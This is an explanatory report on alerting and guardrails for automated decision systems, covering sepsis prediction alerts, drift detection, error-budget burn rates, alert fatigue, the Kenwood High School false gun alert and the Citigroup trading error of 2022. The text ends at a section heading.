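Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems and found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. They set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Precision was higher than the original model's (13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14%), but most alerts were still false.

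The threshold score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, on a scale of 0 to 100. A hospital that copies another hospital's threshold may therefore get far more alerts, or catch far fewer cases, than it expects. Three rival models, COMPOSER, TREWS and Sepsis Watch, have higher reported AUCs than Epic's, but Wong and colleagues describe a high number of alerts as a known limitation of every sepsis model.

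These precision figures count each hospital encounter once. But a nurse may see several alerts for the same patient, and an alert four days before sepsis begins is little help. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold as an alert and required sepsis to follow within 12 hours, they found 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of counting on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. When results were counted by stay, the second version had a precision of 14.5% and an AUC of 0.86. When they were counted by individual prediction, precision was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, and the AUC was 0.62. The hospitals had not yet tuned the model to their own patients. Doing so would probably have improved both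 sets of results.

Many hospitals mute further alerts about a patient for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend some form of muting to reduce the burden of alerts, but acknowledge that it can't make them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because patients who develop sepsis often have an early false alarm, which then mutes a later, well-timed alert. A hospital therefore has to test its muting rule together with the model.

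The number of alerts can also change when the patients change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the original model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. The study didn't measure how many of the extra alerts were correct. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. An automatic warning based on the daily number of sepsis alerts could have shown the rise without any complaint.

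### Measuring drift

Drift measures compare current cases with a reference set, often the data that developers used to train the model. The population stability index (PSI) sorts both sets into the same bins and adds up the differences:

PSI = sum over bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Suppose a storm changes the mix of repair costs for a week:

| Repair cost | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
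|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| $1,000 to $5,000 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| $5,000 to $10,000 | 15% | 25% | 0.051 |
| Over $10,000 | 5% | 15% | 0.110 |
| Total | | | 0.263 |

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, so the alert fires. If each share had moved only half as far, the PSI would have been 0.07. Solozobov (2026) notes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that financial firms widely use the 0.2 threshold, although it has no theoretical basis or known error rate.

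PSI raises more false alarms when each comparison includes fewer cases. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with data that never changed, so every alarm was false. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300. Small samples fill the bins unevenly by chance. With ten bins, n new cases and a large reference set, chance alone produces a PSI of roughly 9/n, which is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200. The insurer can ignore this effect when it checks 100,000 claims together, but not when it checks a branch that handles 50.

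Tracking more measures also produces more false alarms. If the insurer watches 40 form fields, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, there will be at least one false alarm on about a third of days. The usual correction divides the accepted false alarm rate by the number of fields. Singh reports that this reduced false alarms but also lowered sensitivity somewhat. However, the paper's detailed counts for unchanged data are the same with and without the correction.

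A low false alarm count can also be misleading. One method in the test, maximum mean discrepancy, almost never fired on unchanged data, but it also missed nearly all of the drift that Singh had added by shifting people's ages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised few false alarms and fired on up to 90% of the days with drift.

A longer measuring period smooths out chance variation but delays the alarm. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) used a rolling 30-day window and treated the date of a state-of-emergency declaration as the start of drift. The monitor failed to flag 27 of the 479 windows after that date, all in the first 30 days, when the window still contained scans from before the declaration.

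A drift alarm can correctly detect a change in the inputs even when the model is as accurate as before. A storm may bring larger insurance claims, for example, but the model may judge large claims as well as small ones. Retraining it after every such alarm would waste money. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* argues that performance figures alone can miss a change in the inputs, so the alarm is still worth investigating.

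Some newer methods are designed to fire only when a shift does harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the running error has risen above its normal level by more than a chosen tolerance. For the insurer, with a normal rate of 0.8% and a tolerance of 0.4 percentage points, the alert would fire once there was enough evidence that the rate was above 1.2%.

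*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models instead. The method generates many plausible variants of the model and measures how often the original disagrees with the variant that differs from it most. The alert fires when this rate is higher on new data than nearly all the rates recorded on normal data. The method needs no outcomes, but its guarantee depends on assumptions about how the data change. It would probably miss the slow leaks that the insurer's new policy wording excludes, since every variant would have learned the old wording.

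### Waiting for the outcome

The error rate is the most direct measure of a system's decisions, but it can't be calculated until the right answers are known, which often takes time. Solozobov calls this wait a blind period. It lasts days or weeks for card fraud and months or years for insurance claims. The insurer's system decides 96,000 claims a day. If its error rate doubled from 0.8% to 1.6% and appeals revealed this only after 60 days, the system would have made about 46,000 extra mistakes, costing $23 million.

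Random checks shorten the wait. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests them for X-rays that a model clears without a radiologist, because there are no longer the usual two readings to compare. An alert set at six mistakes in the insurer's daily sample of 200 decisions would give about two false alarms a year. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the alert would go off on about 94% of days.

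That threshold is much slower to catch a doubling of the error rate, taking about ten days on average. If the insurer also set a threshold of 20 mistakes over seven days, it would catch a doubling in about 72% of those periods, with false alarms in about 1%. A second person should confirm each mistake, because reviewers get 4% of their usual cases wrong, and the same rate here could add eight false findings a day.

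Software can also estimate the error rate from the model's confidence scores. Solozobov points out that this works only while the model is calibrated. When the relation between the data and the outcome changes, calibration gets worse and the estimated error rate is usually too low.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical models at a large Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The outcomes needed to check their predictions took between 24 hours and eight weeks to arrive. In the first six months, a sepsis model's AUC fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, but its calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.86, a sign that its risk estimates had become too extreme. An alert based on AUC would have missed this change, even though a wrong risk estimate can put a patient on the wrong side of the threshold for a clinical alert.

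Missing inputs and late data were more closely associated with the loss of calibration than changes in patients' demographics were. They are also useful for alerts because they are visible as soon as the model runs. The insurer should count empty fields because doing so takes little effort, even though evidence from four models at one organisation can't establish that missing data caused the decline.

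### Error budgets and burn rates

A service that handles thousands of requests an hour will always have a few failures, and an alert shouldn't wake an engineer for each one. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* starts from a service level objective (SLO), such as a target of 99.9% successful requests over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, which comes to 3,000 failures for the insurer's three million decisions in 30 days.

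The burn rate is the speed at which failures use up this budget:

burn rate = current error rate / error rate that the target allows

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. A burn rate of 14.4 means that 1.44% of requests are failing. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so one hour at this rate uses 14.4/720, or 2%, of the budget. Google recommends these starting points:

| Period | Burn rate | Budget used | Response |
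|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.4 | 2% | Contact the engineer on duty immediately |
| 6 hours | 6 | 5% | Contact the engineer on duty immediately |
| 3 days | 1 | 10% | Open a ticket for the next working day |

Simpler rules work badly. An alert that fires whenever the error rate reaches 0.1% over ten minutes could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its target. If the fault must instead last an hour, a complete outage would use 140% of the month's error budget before the alert fired, and a service that failed completely for five minutes in every ten would never trigger it.

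Google also checks a short period alongside each long one. The one-hour alert fires only if the burn rate over the last five minutes is also above 14.4, so the alert stops soon after the fault ends.

The insurer would have to adapt these numbers because its claims arrive in ten-hour days. Thirty days contain only 300 working hours, so a burn rate of 6 uses 2% of the budget in an hour. That rate means 60 failures in 10,000 claims. A small branch would need a different rule. In Google's example of a service with ten requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of the 30-day budget, a burn rate of 100 for that hour.

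A burn-rate alert also needs failures that software can count immediately, such as claims that receive no answer within ten seconds. The insurer's 100 seriously wrong decisions a day would exactly use up a 0.1% error budget, but the system records each one as a success.

### Failures that raise no alert

Drift measures that use only inputs can't detect a change in how those inputs relate to the outcome. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial drift. A combination of indirect measures detected every case in which the inputs changed, but missed the drift when only their relation to fraud changed. Fraudsters can exploit this by making their transactions resemble legitimate ones.

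*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) used simulated data to weaken the link between work interference and treatment in 20 steps. The classifier's precision fell substantially, but two standard drift measures gave no reliable alarm. Their few alarms also appeared before any drift, so an engineer would have had no reason to trust them.

Faults in the surrounding software can also go unnoticed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse at times between August and early September 2025. Users' complaints in early August looked like normal variation at first, and Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Willison quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude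 often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to find the bugs.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three separate changes in its coding tool and related products, which the company had fixed by April 20, 2026. The changes did not affect the API or the systems that run the model, so alerts on those parts would have had nothing to detect.

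Hospitals depend on complaints too. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a study of radiology monitoring, current practice often consists of informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national survey in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored their AI tools after introducing them in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for drift. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring AI after release and heard repeated calls for guidance on methods.

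Complaints make a better alert when they are counted. The insurer could record how many people phone about a wrong decision for every 10,000 letters and compare the figure with its usual level each day. It should also break down complaints and errors by region, broker and software version. Suppose a fault makes the model wrong on an extra 20% of claims from one broker, who sends 500 a day. The 100 extra mistakes raise the overall error rate from 0.8% to only 0.9%, too small a change for any sensible threshold to catch, but the rise is obvious in that broker's claims.

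## What people do when an alert arrives

An alert about one broker's claims stops the wrong letters from going out only if somebody receives it, believes it and acts on it. The process can break down at any of these steps.

### From message to repair

Suppose the insurer's web form breaks at 9:00 a.m. and an alert fires at 9:10. The software looks up the engineer on duty and sends her a message with ten sample claims (routing). Her phone rings (receipt), and she presses a button to confirm that she is handling it (acknowledgement). She notices an extra zero in every repair cost (judgement) and takes the form offline (action). She closes the alert once the form works again and someone has corrected the damaged claims (closure). If she hadn't answered, the software would have called someone else (escalation). If the claims had looked normal, she would have cancelled the alert (cancellation).

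| Step | How it could fail at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Routing | The rota is out of date, and the message goes to an engineer who left in March |
| Receipt | The message lands in an inbox with 300 others |
| Acknowledgement | The engineer presses the button to stop the noise and returns to her meeting |
| Judgement | The message gives a percentage but no claims, so she assumes it is another false alarm |
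| Action | She finds the fault but has no permission to take the form offline |
| Escalation | Her backup's phone uses the same failed network |
| Cancellation | She calls off a false alarm, but a manager who missed her message shuts the form anyway |
| Closure | She closes the alert when the form works, and nobody corrects the damaged claims |

Real systems fail in similar ways. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital alert that was meant to make admitting doctors check a patient's home medicines but also fired when outpatient clinic staff opened the record. Another alert, about suicide risk, gave nurses no way to act on it from within the message. At the trading firm Knight Capital, staff did not read warning emails in 2012, and ten years later a trader at the bank Citigroup dismissed a long list of pop-up warnings.

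### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, use software from Omnilert to search security camera footage for guns. Omnilert's staff review what the software flags and forward some of it to the district. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's safety staff then validate or cancel each alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes".

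On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends and a bag of crisps. The district gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police department official who works with schools review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
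| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen recalls about eight police cars and officers pointing guns at him. The officers made him kneel and handcuffed him.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education published its findings the following month. The alert went to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police department, The Baltimore Banner reported. The principal opened it as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. Investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the text message about the cancellation. The principal noticed it only after trying to reach the safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

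The human check on the software therefore worked within two minutes. The cancellation failed because it closed the alert in Omnilert's system but left the original image on everyone's phone. The principal's call then started a second report outside that system. Someone from the police department had helped cancel the alert 11 minutes earlier, yet the precinct still sent officers. WMAR also reports a finding that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

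The principal should have contacted the central safety office first. But sending someone a picture of a student who seems to be holding a gun, even just for their awareness, invites them to act on it. The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before turning on the system. The investigators couldn't verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. They found that it had held only a few meetings about the alerts and given no individual training.

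Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, adds that Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Together these figures imply that fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 needed the police. Guns at schools are rare, so even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms. The remaining alerts were not all mistakes, because some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

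The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyses moving objects and doesn't consider race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. A detector can produce more false alarms for one group without using race as an input, so comparing false alarm rates between groups would be stronger evidence either way. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which nobody can find out by testing the software.

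The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and training staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators in November 2025. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School. They moved students and searched the building but found no threat, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

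### The lawsuit of November 2026

Allen and three other students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students.

The complaint contains claims that no court has yet tested. It alleges that officers handcuffed and searched all four teenagers, and that the principal forwarded a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. Matthews reports a further allegation that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. The complaint also says that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives, which goes beyond the inspector general's finding about calls to the police. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith,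 2026) quotes the complaint's accusation that officials "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols".

The students want damages, and they want the system banned until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Their lawyers also propose that every cancellation appear automatically in the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. These steps could have stopped the response at Kenwood if the school's officer had told the precinct where the report came from.

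Omnilert could reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but the software would then be more likely to miss a gun. The company is facing another lawsuit, in which a student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025 alleges that the system failed to detect the gun. Better handling of cancellations would have protected Allen without increasing that risk.

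### Alert fatigue

The principal took a cancelled alert too seriously, but people more often pay too little attention to active ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) explains alert fatigue as a shift from careful thought to quick, habitual judgement, which leads people to dismiss more alerts. It cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and dismissed more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and compared them at a single point in time, so it can't establish that the number of alerts was the cause.

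Most of the research is on software that warns doctors about problems with a prescription, such as two drugs that interact. Doctors override a warning when they dismiss it and prescribe the drug anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Expert reviewers considered 29.4% to 100% of these overrides appropriate. For drug interactions alone, the range was 0% to 95%. Reviewers within each study mostly agreed with one another, so the spread probably comes more from differences between alerts, hospitals and criteria than from disagreement between reviewers.

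Override rates haven't obviously improved since. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 warnings of "very severe" interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, which suggests that most of the warnings were wrongly labelled "very severe". *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that 7.3% of 382 alerts at another hospital were clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen medicines whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure for all alerts may be higher.

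Some overrides are dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at 496 overrides from 2009 to 2011 by the 62 doctors and other prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Reviewers considered 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of conditions such as heart damage or a sharp drop in blood pressure.

A high override rate is poor evidence of fatigue. The insurer's single-claim alert fires 1,089 times a day, and 90 of those alerts are justified. A perfect reviewer would catch all 90 serious mistakes and dismiss the other 999 alerts, an override rate of 92%. An exhausted reviewer who dismissed 95% of the alerts at random would catch four or five of the mistakes. The two override rates are almost the same, so to detect fatigue the insurer has to measure how often reviewers dismiss justified alerts.

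In a survey reported in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), 76% of doctors found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by the number of them and 55% admitted dismissing alerts without reading them.

Attention to alerts doesn't always fade with time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on a warning about certain painkillers that fires only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%, and the rate stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024. The alerts were rare, with 232 to 612 a year, and each concerned a known fact about the patient. Acceptance ranged from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care. Clinicians accepted 40% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, perhaps because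 they already knew how the patient had tolerated it.

### What happened when hospitals cut or ranked their alerts

The hospital in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month, and prescribing didn't change significantly. Those alerts had probably achieved very little. But the result doesn't indicate that doctors then responded better to the remaining alerts, which is the main benefit people expect from removing alerts.

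*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) summarises a more encouraging case. A medical centre's new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew and redesigned the system, which cut alerts by 75% and improved acceptance. Even if the redesign kept every clinically significant alert, about two thirds of the alerts that remained would still have been insignificant.

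Other hospitals rank alerts by severity. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 prescriptions that software flagged during 2024 at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The software used three levels:

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
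|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

Reminders made up 42% of the alerts and accounted for about 1% of the prescriptions stopped. The hospital could probably drop most of them without much loss. Interpreting the other two rows requires more caution because this wasn't an experiment. The rules assigned different kinds of error to different levels, and the mandatory level stopped nearly everything because the software blocked unrevised prescriptions.

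The subject of the alert also seems to matter. The hospital stopped 68% of prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency, but under 2% of those flagged because the drug didn't suit the diagnosis. A wrong dose is easier to correct, whereas a doctor may have good reasons for choosing an unusual drug.

In April 2024, pharmacists revised the dosing rules for a nasal spray for children. Alerts about its dose had numbered two to four a month, but rose to 3,022 in May. Over the year the hospital stopped 85% of the prescriptions flagged for this reason, so doctors can respond to a large number of alerts if the alerts are specific and easy to act on.

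### Alarm limits in industrial plants

Operators of refineries and chemical plants had this problem long before hospitals installed prescribing software. Their main guide, EEMUA 191, was first published in 1999, and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is its fourth edition. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009 and builds on EEMUA 191, as Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) explains.

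Guidance from IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, combines definitions from both documents. An alarm indicates a problem that requires the operator to act, so a message sent only for awareness shouldn't be an alarm. A flood is a period with more alarms than the operator can handle, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and it ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

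The control-system makers ABB and Emerson publish alarm targets. ABB quotes limits from EEMUA 191, and Emerson gives typical targets, along with action limits, the levels at which a plant should act.

| Measure, per operator | EEMUA 191, from ABB | Typical target, from Emerson | Action limit, from Emerson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in ten minutes | Under 1 | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
| Ten minutes after a major upset | Under 10 | – | – |
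| Maximum in any ten minutes | – | 10 | Over 10 |
| High-priority share | 5% | About 5% | Over 15% |
| Medium-priority share | 15% | About 15% | Over 25% |

The two sets agree closely on floods and priorities but differ on normal operation. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, while Emerson's target allows up to 288.

If the insurer's 1,089 single-claim alerts all went to one person, she would get 18 every ten minutes, a flood lasting all day. Handling them at the EEMUA rate would take 19 people. But the limits are meant for operators who must respond to alarms while running a plant. Claims reviewers can work through a queue at their own pace, so the insurer should send the single-claim alerts there and call the engineer only about faults she can fix. A low alert rate isn't enough on its own, since a plant can meet its target by muting useful alarms.

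Limits on priority are also hard to keep. Hills's dissertation compared a company's alarms with these standards and found that the high-priority share averaged five to six times the limit. If the limit was 5%, at least a quarter of all alarms were high priority. Each designer has a reason to rank their own alarm as urgent, because they will get the blame if somebody ignores it. A fixed limit on the overall share makes designers compare their own alarms with everyone else's.

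### Who gets the alert, and what happens if they don't answer

When an alert goes to more people, someone is more likely to see it, but each recipient can assume that another is dealing with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts, and several of their written comments left the decision to another doctor. These comments and the Kenwood case support sending alerts to a short list of people who each have a duty to act, but they don't measure how much that would help.

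A short list of recipients also has a drawback. If only the safety office had received the first Kenwood alert, the principal would never have seen it. But in a real attack, the office's review of the image would have delayed the warning by up to two minutes, which the principal might have used to lock the doors. The district could still warn principals immediately if the message included an instruction to lock the doors or wait, and a cancellation replaced the image on their screens.

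When only a few people receive alerts, automatic escalation helps cover absences. The insurer's software could call the engineer on duty, then a second engineer after five minutes and the head of monitoring after ten. If each misses one call in ten, for unrelated reasons, all three will miss only one alert in 1,000. A shared cause, such as a failed phone network, would make this far more likely. The insurer should therefore have a second way to reach people and plan what the software will do if nobody answers.

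For the broken web form, the software could stop sending refusals after 15 minutes, when 2,500 claims would have arrived. Holding the refusals among them for an hour would do little harm. This calculation is based on how the system is designed and doesn't prove that escalation improves outcomes.

The default matters because people often fail to answer in time. In the Shanghai hospital, a pharmacist who was online could review a doctor's reason for keeping a flagged prescription. If the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds, the software released the prescription. This happened in 295 of 1,384 reviews, about one in five, and the hospital issued 221 of those prescriptions. The time limit keeps patients from waiting, but it also counts no response as approval. For a dangerous drug, the software should pass the case to a second pharmacist instead.

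The escalation timer should also keep running after the engineer acknowledges the alert. If she presses the button at 9:12 and nobody has closed the alert by 9:40, the software should call someone else. Before each call, it should check whether anyone has cancelled the alert, or it could repeat the principal's mistake.

### Which alerts should interrupt people

An interruptive alert stops people from working until they respond to it. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), based on interviews at a teaching hospital, argues that how much an alert interrupts should be proportional to how critical the problem is and should take into account what the person is doing at the time. Interviews can't show that this saves patients, but the idea is consistent with the Shanghai results, where an alert that required a response stopped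 far more prescriptions than a reminder did.

At the insurer, an alert about a $500,000 payment to a newly changed bank account should interrupt a clerk, because the money may be gone within the hour, but a weekly drift report should go into a ticket.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists severity levels, required reasons for overriding serious warnings, and software that learns to hide the alerts each doctor ignores. Studies at single hospitals have shown that all three are feasible. The software is the riskiest, because if it learns from an exhausted doctor's habits, it will also hide alerts the doctor was wrong to ignore.

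### Reviewing the alerts that nobody acts on

The practical case is clearest for reviewing ignored alerts, because a few rules often produce a large share of all alerts. In the teaching hospital with the 38,409 warnings, one combination of two types of blood thinner caused 49.8% of them. For industrial plants, Emerson sets the action limit for the ten most frequent alarms combined at 20% of all alarms. Some of the hospital's false positives had simple causes, such as a screening period that was too long, which engineers can correct without changing the other rules.

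Organisations may not look for these faults if they consider the alerts successful. The interview study found that hospital administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped with regulations or safety events, while the people receiving it wanted it to change decisions and help patients. After the Kenwood incident, Baltimore County school officials used a similar standard to the administrators' when they said that Omnilert had worked as intended.

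For each alert, the insurer should record whether a reviewer opened it, what they did and whether they were right. It could then fix or remove the worst rules in a monthly review. It shouldn't remove a rule just because reviewers usually dismiss its alerts, since the few justified ones may be worth the effort of checking the rest.

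## Fixed rules that limit outputs and actions

A fixed rule is the simplest kind of guardrail. People decide in advance what the software must not do, so the rule can hold or block a wrong decision without waiting for anyone, whereas an alert prevents harm only if somebody responds in time. A fixed rule also always gives the same result for the same case.

| Kind of rule | Example at the insurer | An error it would miss |
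|---|---|---|
| Format check | The date of damage must be a real date | A real date in the wrong year |
| Allowed range | A burst-pipe repair must cost $50 to $50,000 | $24,000 typed instead of $2,400 |
| Eligibility rule | The policy must have been active on the date of damage | A false date that falls within the policy |
| Limit per case | No payment above the policy's limit | A second claim for the same damage |
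| Limit per hour | No more than 700 refusals in any 60 minutes | A fault that adds 50 wrong refusals an hour |
| Two-person approval | Two employees approve any payment above $50,000 | A second approver who doesn't open the invoice |
| List of permitted actions | An AI agent may read claims and draft letters | A misleading letter |

### Three rules for the claims system

The insurer could write three of these rules out in full:

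1. If the policy was not active on the date of damage, don't pay. Send the claim to a reviewer.
2. If a payment exceeds $50,000, hold it until two employees approve it. Neither may be the person who last changed the bank account.
3. If the system has sent 700 refusals in the last 60 minutes, hold all further refusals and call the engineer on duty.

The policyholder may have mistyped the date, so the eligibility rule sends the claim to a reviewer instead of refusing it. The approval rule protects against one careless or dishonest employee, but not if the second approver always trusts the first and signs without checking.

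The cap on refusals catches errors that no rule about a single claim would detect. Suppose the insurer normally refuses 5% of claims, or 500 an hour. A fault in the web form then adds a zero to many repair costs, and refusals rise to 3,000 an hour, or 50 a minute. Each refusal looks ordinary, since some repairs really do cost $24,000. But the total climbs quickly:

refusals in the last 60 minutes = 500 + (50 − 8.3) × minutes since the fault began.

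The total reaches 700 after about five minutes. By then the system has wrongly refused about 200 people, compared with 2,500 if the fault had run for an hour. If the fault began at 9:00, a counter that resets on the hour would take 14 minutes to reach 700, and the system would wrongly refuse about 580 people.

A storm could trigger the insurer's hourly cap on refusals even when the system is working correctly. If claims doubled to 20,000 an hour, the usual 5% refusal rate would produce 1,000 refusals. The insurer could instead cap the share of claims refused at 7%, but the system could then send 1,400 refusals an hour at that volume. The share is better for distinguishing a fault from a busy day, so the insurer could use it to trigger an alert. It could still base the block on the number of refusals, which limits how many people a fault can harm.

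### Limits on trading orders

Trading firms use similar rules, and regulators have published detailed accounts of how they fail. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), usually called Rule 15c3-5, applies to American brokers with direct access to an exchange. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's controls must reject it if:

- its price or size is outside set limits, either alone or together with other orders over a short period
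- it appears to be a duplicate
- it would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit.

The broker must control these financial checks itself and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule gives no figures, so each broker chooses its own "appropriate" limits. Many choose badly, according to the *Market Access Rule* guidance from FINRA, which oversees American brokers. Common faults include limits that don't suit the firm's business, checks that leave out certain types of order, and separate systems whose totals nobody adds up.

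### The Citigroup error of 2 May 2022

Britain has similar requirements, and Citigroup's London trading company broke them. The regulators that investigated were the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 shares in 13 countries.

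The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. The price data was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override every soft block with one click, and chose the override. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which applied to any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The hard blocks cancelled only 58 orders, presumably because some orders broke both limits. A final box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

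| What happened to the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading algorithm sold the shares in small portions to spread the sales over the day, which limited the damage. By 9:10, when the trader noticed the error and cancelled the orders, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Some of these sales came from orders that its controls later suspended. A European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the start. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

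Monitoring staff didn't stop the error either. The team that monitored these orders had gone on scheduled leave and handed over to another desk eight minutes before the pop-up. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't escalate them. While prices fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and checked the news to find out why.

### Why the hard blocks stopped only part of the basket

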